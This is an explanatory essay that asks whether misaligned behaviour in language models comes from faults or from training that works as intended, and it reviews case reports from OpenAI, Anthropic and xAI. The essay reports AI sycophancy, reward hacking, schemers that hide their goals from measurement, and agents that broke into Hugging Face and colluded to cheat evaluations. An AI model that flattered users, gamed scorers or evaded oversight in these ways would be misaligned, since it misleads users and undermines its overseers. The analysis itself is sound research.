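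Training can easily leave a model in this state. In the earlier worked example, the same reward for flattery produced a model that flattered 86% of the time under a weak KL penalty and 23% of the time under a stronger one. The error-incoherence of the flattery is 0.14 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, although the users, their preferences and the algorithm are the same and each model is exactly at its optimum. Pretraining has a similar effect, because a model that predicts text well has to reproduce the variety in it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, and the theory of hallucination explains such inconsistent errors without assuming any fault.

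Faults can also produce consistent errors. If someone swaps two labels throughout the training data, the model will learn to swap those two categories every time. Its errors will be almost entirely bias, and an observer who took consistency as a sign of a learned goal would miss the real cause.

A better test would measure consistency in models whose training history is known. Graham and colleagues did this with a method they developed, which doesn't need a correct answer. They asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, on topics that either had high stakes or an obvious good answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then grouped the answers to each question into positions, separating answers that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some released in 2026, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure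 code averaged about 2.4. When asked who it was, it described five incompatible identities across its answers.

This could have happened without any failure in the fine-tuning software. However, the insecure-code model's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell from 94% to 78%, which gives some support to the idea that this training damages a model. Loss of ability can't fully explain the inconsistency, since a version trained on the Hitler answers was also inconsistent but scored 95%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency in a separate pair of models fine-tuned on politically slanted economics answers.

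These results complicate the persona account of emergent misalignment. Some inconsistency fits the account, because fine-tuning may leave a model divided between a helpful character and a malicious one, and either could appear in a new conversation. But the model trained on the Hitler answers was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who the model was. This looks more like a subject the model brings up everywhere than a character it has adopted.

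The test behind the chat models' low figure may favour those models. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the questions they count as clear are largely on subjects that developers train models to answer well.

### Bias relative to what?

Calculating variance requires only a model's answers, but calculating bias also requires someone to choose a target. In the earlier example, two companies have identical models, but one wants a candid adviser and the other wants a companion that gives praise. If both models flatter users 86% of the time, the first company measures an error of 0.86 and an incoherence of 0.14, while the second measures an error of 0.14 and an incoherence of 0.86. The first would conclude that its model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and the second that its model makes occasional mistakes.

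A commenter on LessWrong objected that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so a perfect player would count as incoherent. This is true if the target is a particular move, but not if the target is the best mixture of moves.

Hägele and colleagues are open about this dependence, and chose tasks with correct answers or automatic tests because of it. Their paper also divides bias into two parts:

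bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

The second part of the bias covers rewards that fail to capture what the developers want, including those that lead to flattery and reward hacking. The researchers believe it was negligible in their tasks. They had therefore set aside the cases where the shared-origin explanation applies best, so their results provide little evidence about that explanation at the level of the training signal. They expect this part of the bias to dominate when the objective is badly specified, since more capable models should reduce both the variance and the first part towards zero.

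Hidden goals are harder to fit into this framework. In the critical post, the critic complains that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well under observation while pursuing a goal of their own. One of the researchers replied that schemers fit easily, because consistently achieving an outcome the developers don't want is bias. In a separate exchange with a commenter, the critic wrote that schemers would look "incoherent" but friendly during the measurement. Both can be right, since the bias would appear only on questions where the model acted on its goal. If it did so on none of the test questions, all of its measured error would come from ordinary mistakes, and increasing the number of samples from 30 to 30,000 wouldn't reveal the bias.

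## Case reports from deployed systems

A company has its own model's training data, scores and record of recent changes, so it can sometimes trace a strange behaviour to its cause. A few companies have published what they found, and the most complete account is of a strange behaviour involving goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company first noticed in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and a single "little goblin" was harmless.

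Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy added an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

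The instruction explains some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. It compared answers the model had written during RL that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, one of the scores, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to be higher for the answers that mentioned the creatures.

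The comparison doesn't fully separate the word's effect on the score from that of the writing around it. An answer containing "goblin" is probably more playful in other ways too, and the score was supposed to reward playfulness. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answer and scoring it again. But the result would have made little difference to training, because RL makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't raise the score.

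OpenAI applied this score only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, if they rose from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.04% of other answers. We would expect this pattern if training multiplied the odds of a goblin mention by about four in every context, since the odds of a rare event nearly equal its probability. Training made the model mention goblins more often, but barely taught it to limit them to users who had chosen Nerdy.

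The habit of mentioning goblins could also spread through the training data. OpenAI reuses some of the answers a model writes during RL as fine-tuning examples, so a model can pick up the habit by imitation. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Byrnes expects cheating to pass from one model to another in the same way. OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from the model generalising beyond the Nerdy instruction.

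The repair only partly worked. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the score that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. The habit remained because withdrawing Nerdy had only removed an instruction that brought it out. OpenAI therefore told GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The company does not report results for a model trained entirely without the score and the affected examples, which would properly test the repair.

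The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the reward signal "faulty". The signal was certainly a poor measure of nerdiness, but OpenAI describes no crash or coding mistake that would make it a malfunction, only a preference for creature metaphors that the company had not known about. The same signal encouraged the goblins along with the playful style that OpenAI wanted, which supports the shared-origin explanation at the level of the training signal. The goblins' spread to other personalities supports it at the level of generalisation.

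A habit as trivial as mentioning goblins is easier to measure than flattery, because researchers can count the mentions but would have to decide whether each compliment was deserved.

### What testing missed in GPT-4o

OpenAI's second account of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 identified the cause more precisely than its first. In the first, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary part of training. OpenAI did not disclose until the second account, on 2 May, that the update had introduced a new score based on those clicks. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had criticised the first account as "relatively thin". He welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage,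 but called the flattery "an AI personality bug", although neither account describes a bug in the usual sense.

OpenAI had tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial, but this was not enough because their effects could add up. Suppose the main score gives a candid answer 0.6 points more than a flattering one. One change shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery, and another by 0.3. The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but it scores 0.1 points lower after both.

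OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it. The model generally did well on automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. A small group of users seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the experts and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

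The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the new training score also used. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI accepts that the trial lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. As with the goblins in Codex, the company used an instruction to counteract a habit that seems to have come largely from training. Even if such an instruction works, it doesn't show that the previous instructions caused the problem.

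OpenAI's later plans also mostly change the choices it makes about its models, rather than repair a fault. It intends to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

### A reversed sign and a copying habit

An older OpenAI project provides an example of each explanation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue a passage of fiction cheerfully. People read the start of a passage and chose the happiest of four continuations. The researchers used these choices for RLHF with a KL penalty.

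While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the score. Training should have maximised the average of

r − β log(p/p₀)

where r is again the score and p₀ the starting model's probability. Reversing the whole expression would have rewarded the model for moving away from natural text, and would probably have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals of the penalty seem to have cancelled out, leaving

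−r − β log(p/p₀)

The model learned to write natural text with the lowest possible scores. The researchers had told the people choosing continuations to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

The formula for the RL optimum shows how large the effect of one wrong sign can be. Suppose explicit text starts at a probability of 0.1% and scores four units less than the alternative, and β is 0.5. The correct sign lowers the odds of explicit text by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, to roughly one in three million, while the wrong sign raises them by the same factor, bringing its probability to 75%.

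This case clearly supports the malfunction explanation, because a sign error made the code do something its programmers did not intend. With the correct sign, the same method produced continuations that people preferred to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time. But the output could become so bad only because people gave sound judgments, the reward model learned them, and the optimiser efficiently increased the reversed score. A fault therefore doesn't have to produce confused or random behaviour.

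It is less clear whether the fault was in the training signal or the update rule. The RL update multiplies the score by a gradient, so reversing the sign of the score has the same effect as reversing that part of the update. The training signal is the better explanation here, because the penalty still pushed in the right direction.

The bug ran while the researchers were asleep, and they discovered it only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories that would let anyone rating the text stop the training.

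In the same project, the researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise articles, and it learned to copy whole sentences. They had told the people rating the summaries to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives figures for four versions of the model on news articles. The researchers checked the accuracy of 30 summaries from each.

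| Version of GPT-2 | Summary sentences copied from the article | Accurate summaries, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning for summaries | 8% | 6 |
| Fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 16% | 19 |
| Human-written summaries, then RL | 30% | 20 |
| RL only | 98% | 29 |

Accuracy and copying increased together across these versions, which gives some support to the shared-origin explanation. Sentences copied from an article are usually accurate. The starting model sometimes copied, its copied summaries were accurate, and RL reinforced them. However, the versions also differ in the kind and amount of training they received, so the pattern alone can't show that the same score caused both changes.

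Raters preferred the RL model's copied summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles. Accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because Ziegler and colleagues thought the human-written summaries were also accurate and captured the main point better. The researchers suspect that many raters saved time by checking for copying and choosing the summaries that copied the article. The raters' preferences differed from the researchers' without any mistake in the code.

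### Bugs in the software that runs Claude

All the behaviours described so far came at least partly from training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs, unrelated to training, that made the company's Claude models give worse answers between August and early September 2025.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic divided requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users were much more affected than others.

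Another bug came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never have appeared. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some of Claude's code had obvious syntax errors.

The third came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and separate software selects from the most likely ones. The bug sometimes caused this software to drop the most likely piece. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives 70% to Paris, 20% to Lyon and 10% to Nice. If the software drops Paris, it will choose Lyon two-thirds of the time and Nice one-third, even though the model still gives Paris the highest probability.

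Anthropic noticed missing words in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, which exposed a deeper bug. The effects were hard to reproduce because they could change depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and switched to an exact method for selecting the most likely text. None of these repairs required further training. The malfunction explanation fits all three bugs, but they are not misaligned behaviour as defined earlier, because the model had not learned to insert Thai greetings. The bugs show that the systems that run a model can fail, but they do not show that such failures produce flattery or deception.

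The bugs were also hard to detect. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that cause a sudden drop in a test score and point to a specific change. Anthropic's bugs didn't cause such a drop or point to a specific change. Its tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and users on different platforms reported different symptoms. GPT-4o also passed OpenAI's tests despite its flattery, so a good test result doesn't show which explanation is right.

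### Grok's instructions

A change to a model's instructions can alter its behaviour without any retraining. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI blamed such changes for three episodes involving its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). The company removed it after users objected.

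In May 2025, Grok started writing about "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about subjects such as baseball and video games. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025), and that the change had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's prompts.

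Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had already suspected that Grok was following an instruction. She posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and received an answer about South Africa. Chatbots usually vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever the question. The sudden appearance of the same topic in unrelated conversations was better evidence of an instruction than this consistency, which training can also produce.

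The company says that in both episodes Grok followed instructions that an employee should not have added. Following instructions is one of the main things developers train chatbots to do, so neither episode provides much evidence about how training produces undesired behaviour.

The third episode is harder to explain by instructions alone. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a code update had restored old instructions for 16 hours. After running experiments, the company blamed the instructions to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to be engaging. It said these led Grok to repeat and reinforce extremist views that other users had already expressed. xAI removed the old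 code and reorganised the system.

xAI's experiments come close to the ideal test of repair if they changed only the instructions, because the model stayed the same. Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* reports that the company also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of what changed on 7 July, but that change can't fully explain what Grok wrote. None of the lines that xAI identified mentions Hitler. A model has to learn what it means to reflect someone's tone, and whether to do so when the tone is antisemitic. Engadget also reports that some replies contained Nazi references that users had not prompted, which are difficult to explain as an echo of their posts.

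xAI could have tested how much the model contributed by giving the same instructions to other chatbots. If those chatbots had replied to extremist posts without joining in, that would have been evidence that Grok's training was part of the cause.

xAI gave a different kind of explanation for two problems with Grok 4, a model it released in the same month. In a statement that Willison (2025) copied to his blog, the company said that Grok 4 searched the internet when a user asked for its surname, and sometimes found jokes about "MechaHitler". When a user asked for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align its answer with the company's. The statement mentions no faulty code and describes a search that followed from the model's own reasoning. xAI again responded by changing the prompts, which shows how little the choice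 of repair reveals about the cause.

### Which cases become public

Nearly everything known about the causes of these cases comes from the companies responsible for them. A company may find it less embarrassing to blame an employee or a bug than its choice of training scores, and outsiders usually lack the data to check. The February change to Grok is an exception, because users could read the line in the prompt. Even an honest company may stop looking once it has found a plausible cause and the behaviour has stopped.

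Published cases also give a misleading impression of how common each cause is. A bug often begins on a particular date and disappears when someone reverses the change that caused it, whereas a habit that several training scores have reinforced over many months may have no identifiable start. Suppose that 20 of 100 incidents come from faults and 80 from training that worked as intended. If companies trace and publish half of the faults but only one in twenty of the other cases, the public will see ten faults and four other cases, and faults will seem to cause 71% of incidents instead of 20%. The bias could also run the other way, because companies fix many routine bugs without telling anyone, while odd stories, such as one about goblins, attract readers.

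Serious incidents can be hard to trace to a cause in training, even when outsiders investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The research organisation METR found that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked (SC Media UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, 2026). That finding doesn't establish which part of training produced the motive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Redwood Research (2026), which took part in the investigation, says the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

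### The cases compared

The table lists the cases that a company has at least partly explained. "Not involved" means the reported cause arose after training.

| Case | What was at fault | Did training work as specified? | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | A score for nerdy style that also favoured creature words | Yes, as far as OpenAI reports | OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the score and filtered the data; GPT-5.5 still needed an instruction |
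| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | A combination of changes, including a score based on clicks, that weakened the main score | Yes, as far as OpenAI reports | A prompt change, then a return to the previous version |
| GPT-2's copying, 2019 | Raters' preference for copied sentences | Yes | The researchers report no full repair; training on human-written summaries first reduced copying, but also accuracy |
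| GPT-2's explicit text, 2019 | Code that reversed the sign of the score | No, although the optimiser worked | Training with the correct sign |
| Claude's degraded answers, 2025 | Wrong routing, a wrong server setting and a compiler bug | Not involved | Corrected routing, reversed changes and an exact selection method |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Instructions added by employees without approval, according to xAI | Not involved | xAI removed the instructions |
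| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by a code update, according to xAI | Not involved according to xAI, but the model's training may have contributed | xAI removed the old code |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | The model's own reasoning, according to xAI | Unknown | Prompt changes |

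## Comparisons with disease and where they fail

In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) classifies GPT-4o's flattery as a disorder, case 16 in his atlas of 20. He calls it iatrogenic, meaning caused by treatment, because he believes that repeated rounds of RLHF meant to make the model more helpful made it more sycophantic.

A disorder usually implies dysfunction, the failure of a part or system to do what it is supposed to do. If the shared-origin explanation is right, nothing in GPT-4o's training failed, so either "disorder" is the wrong word here or a disorder can come from a process that works. Which is true depends on what counts as dysfunction, and philosophers disagree about what determines what a part or system is supposed to do.

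### Dysfunction in living things

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, defines health by comparing an organism with others of its species, sex and age group. A part's normal function is what it typically contributes, within that group, to the organism's survival and reproduction. An organism is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency in the situations that usually require them. A disease is an internal state that reduces one of these abilities below the typical level.

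Boorse means this definition to be free of value judgements. Being short may spoil someone's life more than a mild allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots, but being unable to regrow a leg is not, because humans typically can't. Lucky accidents do not create functions. A squirrel might escape being run over because its tail caught in a crack, but protection from cars is not a function of squirrels' tails.

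In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) argues that Boorse can't keep values out of his definition of health, because someone has to choose the comparison group and the facts don't determine which choice is right. If heavy drinkers were their own comparison group, for example, a damaged liver would be typical and so would count as healthy.

Jerome Wakefield's account of mental disorder deliberately includes values. As Lilienfeld and Marino (1995) summarise it in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", where "harmful" is a value judgement and "dysfunction" is the failure of a system to work as natural selection designed it. Lilienfeld and Marino object that many mental functions are by-products of evolution, not direct adaptations. Reading is a plausible example, since writing is too recent for natural selection to have designed a reading system.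 A severe difficulty with reading would then involve no failure of an evolved function, unless an older system that reading relies on had failed. Lilienfeld and Marino propose that disorder is a concept with fuzzy edges, like the everyday concepts that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied.

Neander argues in *Functions as Selected Effects* that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping explains why we have hearts. A heart that has stopped still has this history, so we can say that it has failed, not just that it is a different kind of organ.

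Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* defends a historical definition of function similar to Neander's, but the difference in wording matters for machines. Buller, another philosopher of biology, quotes both. Neander's definition mentions organisms, ancestors and genotypes, so as written it does not cover a language model. Millikan's requires only that an item exists because it was reproduced from ancestors with similar traits, and that those traits had useful effects. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* argues that Millikan's theory can also assign functions to traits that selection produces within a single lifetime.

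RL looks like that kind of selection because it strengthens a way of answering when earlier answers of the same sort scored well. Pretraining fits less well, since gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make a given text more likely, without selecting among rival answers.

### Functions that come from designers

A corkscrew is for removing corks because someone designed it to do that. In the early twentieth century, the French philosopher Edmond Goblot tried to explain the functions of artefacts and living things with one idea. According to *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2020), he held that functions are selected effects, and counted both natural selection and intelligent design as selection.

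This works for a corkscrew because the designer who wants the cork out also picks the shape that gets it out. In a trained model, selection doesn't depend only on what the designers want. OpenAI's staff wanted helpful answers, but training selected answers partly on the basis of users' clicks. Even the staff's decision to release the April update may have unintentionally favoured flattery, because it relied partly on users' reactions.

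Software may also fail in fewer ways than a physical tool can. In *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero say an artefact has a dysfunction when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and a misfunction when it does its job but also has unwanted effects. A kettle that no longer heats water has a dysfunction, while one that boils water but gives you a shock has a misfunction. They argue that software can misfunction in a limited sense but can't have a dysfunction. A single kettle can wear out, but every copy of a program follows the same code, so if the program does the wrong thing, the mistake is in its design.

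A chatbot that answers questions and also flatters would count as misfunctioning. The argument fits language models in that copies of a model do not wear out individually. It fits less well when it traces errors back to the people who specified and wrote the program, because nobody specified or wrote GPT-4o's parameters.

### Verdicts on a flattering model

The table shows how each account applies to the two flattering models from the start of this discussion, GPT-4o and the imagined model whose accuracy score crashed. The entries for Neander and Millikan depend on the assumption that reward in training can stand in for natural selection.

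| Account | What sets the standard | Flattery rewarded by clicks | Flattery after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boorse | What is typical of a comparison group | Depends on the group | Depends on the group |
| Wakefield | Evolved function, plus harm | No dysfunction, because the model has no evolved functions | The same |
| Neander and Millikan, extended | The effect that earned reward | The model works | The model works |
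| Designers' intentions | What the developers wanted | The model fails, if they wanted candour | The model fails, if they wanted candour |
| Floridi, Fresco and Primiero | What the software is supposed to do, and its side effects | The model misfunctions | The model misfunctions |

Boorse's definition of disease is the hardest to apply to flattery. Judging by Sharma and colleagues' results, some flattery is typical of assistants, but the April version of GPT-4o flattered more than the version OpenAI went back to. Chatbots also don't survive or reproduce, except in the loose sense that companies keep and build on the models people use. Flattery might well help a model survive and reproduce in that sense.

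The last two columns agree in every row, although a fault caused the flattery in only one of the two models. We cannot use any of these accounts to find where a behaviour came from unless we apply it to the training equipment as well as the model. The program that scored accuracy was an artefact with a clear purpose, which it stopped serving when it crashed, while the program that counted clicks kept working. Deciding whether a model has a disorder therefore does not settle whether a fault caused its behaviour.

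Selection history is also little help with behaviour that training did not reward. The model fine-tuned on insecure code praised Nazis, though none of its fine-tuning examples did. On Neander's account, such answers are by-products of the selected effect, like the sound of a beating heart, and are neither a function nor a failure of one.

### Clinical descriptions of AI behaviour

Most researchers who use clinical language for AI do not try to settle what dysfunction is. Nell Watson and Ali Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) catalogues 32 AI disorders in the style of a psychiatric manual and offers their names as analogies. Jeong also says that his medical terms are analogies, but he wants to base the categories on causes rather than symptoms. For example, one model may state falsehoods because its training data contained errors, and another because its instructions press it to answer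 even when it is unsure. He would give the first further training and rewrite the second's instructions.

Jeong traces seven of his 20 cases to RLHF. In one of them, a user gave an agent 312 instructions over 30 days, 76 of which were ambiguous. The agent asked no questions about them and interpreted 54% of the ambiguous ones correctly. Jeong gives this behaviour a clinical name, "clarification aversion syndrome". He suggests that the RLHF training signal, which also produces desired behaviour, penalises questions because they make a model look incompetent.

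The evidence for it is thin. All eight of the atlas's field cases concern this one agent, which reported on itself, and nobody compared it with a copy trained on different rewards. Jeong grades the evidence for all 20 cases in the atlas, and by his own grading only one rests on a controlled experiment and no outside group has replicated any.

In the one experiment, instructions to compete cut a model's rate of cooperation in a game from 95% to 20%, which Jeong classifies as "override pathology". But developers train models to follow instructions, so a model that competes when told to is doing what it was trained to do. The result is a pathology only if the cooperative default was the healthy state, and the experiment can't show that.

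Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, look for disorder inside the network and define it without mentioning feelings. They rely on a theory in which the symptoms of a mental disorder cause one another. For example, guilt may cause low mood, which causes hopelessness, which deepens the guilt, so the symptoms persist after the original trigger has gone. In a simple version with two symptoms, each symptom's strength at the next step is k times the other's current strength. If both start at 1, they fade to 0.07 after 25 steps when k is 0.9, but stay at 1 when k is 1.

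The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to recognise 12 symptoms in a model's activity, six from depression and six from mania. The model then answered 30 questions about such symptoms in each of 50 rounds. The only context for each question was the model's latest answers to the other 29. The researchers steered one symptom upwards for the first 25 rounds, then stopped. In Qwen3-32B, other symptoms rose too, mostly from the same diagnosis, and many stayed high after the steering ended. The effects were stronger in larger models.

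This is good evidence that the features influence one another across answers. It is weaker evidence of illness, because from round 26 onwards the model was reading its own gloomy answers, and any writer trying to be consistent would continue in the same tone. Lee and colleagues consider this explanation, and the possibility that the model adopts a persona, but argue that such alternatives either complement their own account or fit the data less well. A comparison with wanted traits such as patience and candour would help, because the researchers took their features from lists of symptoms and their main results do not show whether wanted traits sustain themselves in the same way. If they do, the loop is an ordinary run-time process that keeps a model in character, whether or not that character is depressed.

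Researchers can deliberately produce similar patterns through fine-tuning. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained models on 1,000 examples based on everyday situations, such as a neighbour looking at your house. Each example listed four numbered reactions, two healthy and two paranoid, and they trained the models to reply with the number of a paranoid one. They used another 1,000 examples to do the same for depression. The trained models then gave more probability to negative or threatening words when completing unrelated sentences.

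The researchers also trained copies to pick the healthy reactions. One copy completed "I feel" with "grateful" 40% of the time. The same procedure produced cheerful or depressed responses depending on which numbers were in the data, and in both cases the pattern spread from single digits to open-ended language. This supports the shared-origin explanation as it applies to generalisation, and is a small positive result on the test of spread.

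In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) makes the boldest claim, arguing that the process intended to make language models safe systematically generates disorder. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, compares aligned models to sex offenders who learn in treatment to explain exactly why their actions were wrong, while whatever led them to offend remains. The evidence comes from 262 simulations in which groups of AI agents interacted under various restrictions. In seven of eight combinations of model and language, the groups became more disturbed when they could not see the censorship than when they could. Under more elaborate safety instructions, agents also complied outwardly while showing more signs of inner conflict in their private monologues.

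Fukui's experiments varied filters and instructions at run time. They did not compare models with and without alignment training, so they can't show that such training causes disorder. The most elaborate instructions told each agent to check everything it wrote against a list of principles, which alone could prompt monologues about conflicts with those principles. Fukui also cites Betley and colleagues as having shown that narrow alignment training has broad bad effects, but they trained models on insecure code. Alignment training does not seem necessary for those effects, since they also appear in models with little or no safety training.

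### Whether a model is ill or repeating text about illness

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about illness. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its answers indicated little or no anxiety at first, and high anxiety after it was given an account of a traumatic event such as an ambush. A relaxation text then brought the score part of the way back down. GPT-4 might have been in an anxious state that the exercise relieved, or it might have predicted, from textbooks and first-person accounts, how someone would answer after each text. A rat that stops trying to escape electric shocks is a better model of depression in this respect, because it cannot have learned the behaviour from written descriptions of helplessness.

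Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Most compared the machine with an identical copy that did not go through the same history, which is a sound way to show that the history caused the change. None ruled out the possibility that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. Three tested one psychiatric theory against its rivals, all with inconclusive results.

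They also distinguish states that vanish in a new conversation, as GPT-4's anxiety would, from states that last because they are stored in the parameters, as in the models trained on insecure code. Only a lasting state could show that a treatment had changed the model itself.

Their standard applies to claims about human illness, and a model could in principle have a disorder that no human has. A behaviour can also be harmful even if the model extrapolated it from text. The persona account similarly explains emergent misalignment as a model answering the way it has learned that villains answer, but the insecure code such a model writes is still insecure.

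### Testing the comparison point by point

A doctor normally knows what a healthy patient would be like. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing a machine with an identical copy, which is a better baseline than any patient has. But the copy can show what changed without showing that the earlier state was healthy. Del Pinal and colleagues started from a model that was mostly unsafe, and Milano and Marocco had to train their healthy baseline.

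Boorse gets his baseline by averaging over a species, whose design natural selection keeps stable for very long periods, whereas companies replace models within months. His main definition would also count conditions that affect everybody, such as lung irritation from polluted air, as normal. His tentative solution is to treat any limitation caused by the environment as a disease, leaving only the organism's own nature as the standard. Flattery that turns up in every assistant looks like a similar case, but the solution would not work here, because removing everything that training data and scores put into a language model would leave only random numbers.

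Some AI misbehaviour has an outside cause, such as an instruction that an attacker plants on a web page. The closest thing to an infection is a trait that passes between models through training data, as when one model's preference for owls passed to another through lists of numbers. The trait spreads because the second model imitates its data, which is what its developers built it to do. A virus, by contrast, has its own ancestry, in which selection favoured the ability to infect. The comparison with disease in general does not depend on finding a pathogen, since the American Medical Association's list of diseases, which Boorse uses to test his definition, includes birth defects, broken bones and gunshot wounds.

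A body also repairs some damage by itself, whereas a deployed model does not, because its parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next. A new conversation removes an anxious tone only because the text that prompted it is gone. During RL, the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, much as sweating lowers a high temperature, but it pulls equally hard whether the starting model was flattering or honest. A few hundred good examples restored GPT-4o's behaviour after harmful fine-tuning, but researchers supplied them, so this was treatment rather than healing. The difference matters less than it might seem, because Boorse denies that health is generally a matter of maintaining equilibrium. Growth and reproduction disturb equilibrium, and deafness and sterility are diseases but not failures of equilibrium.

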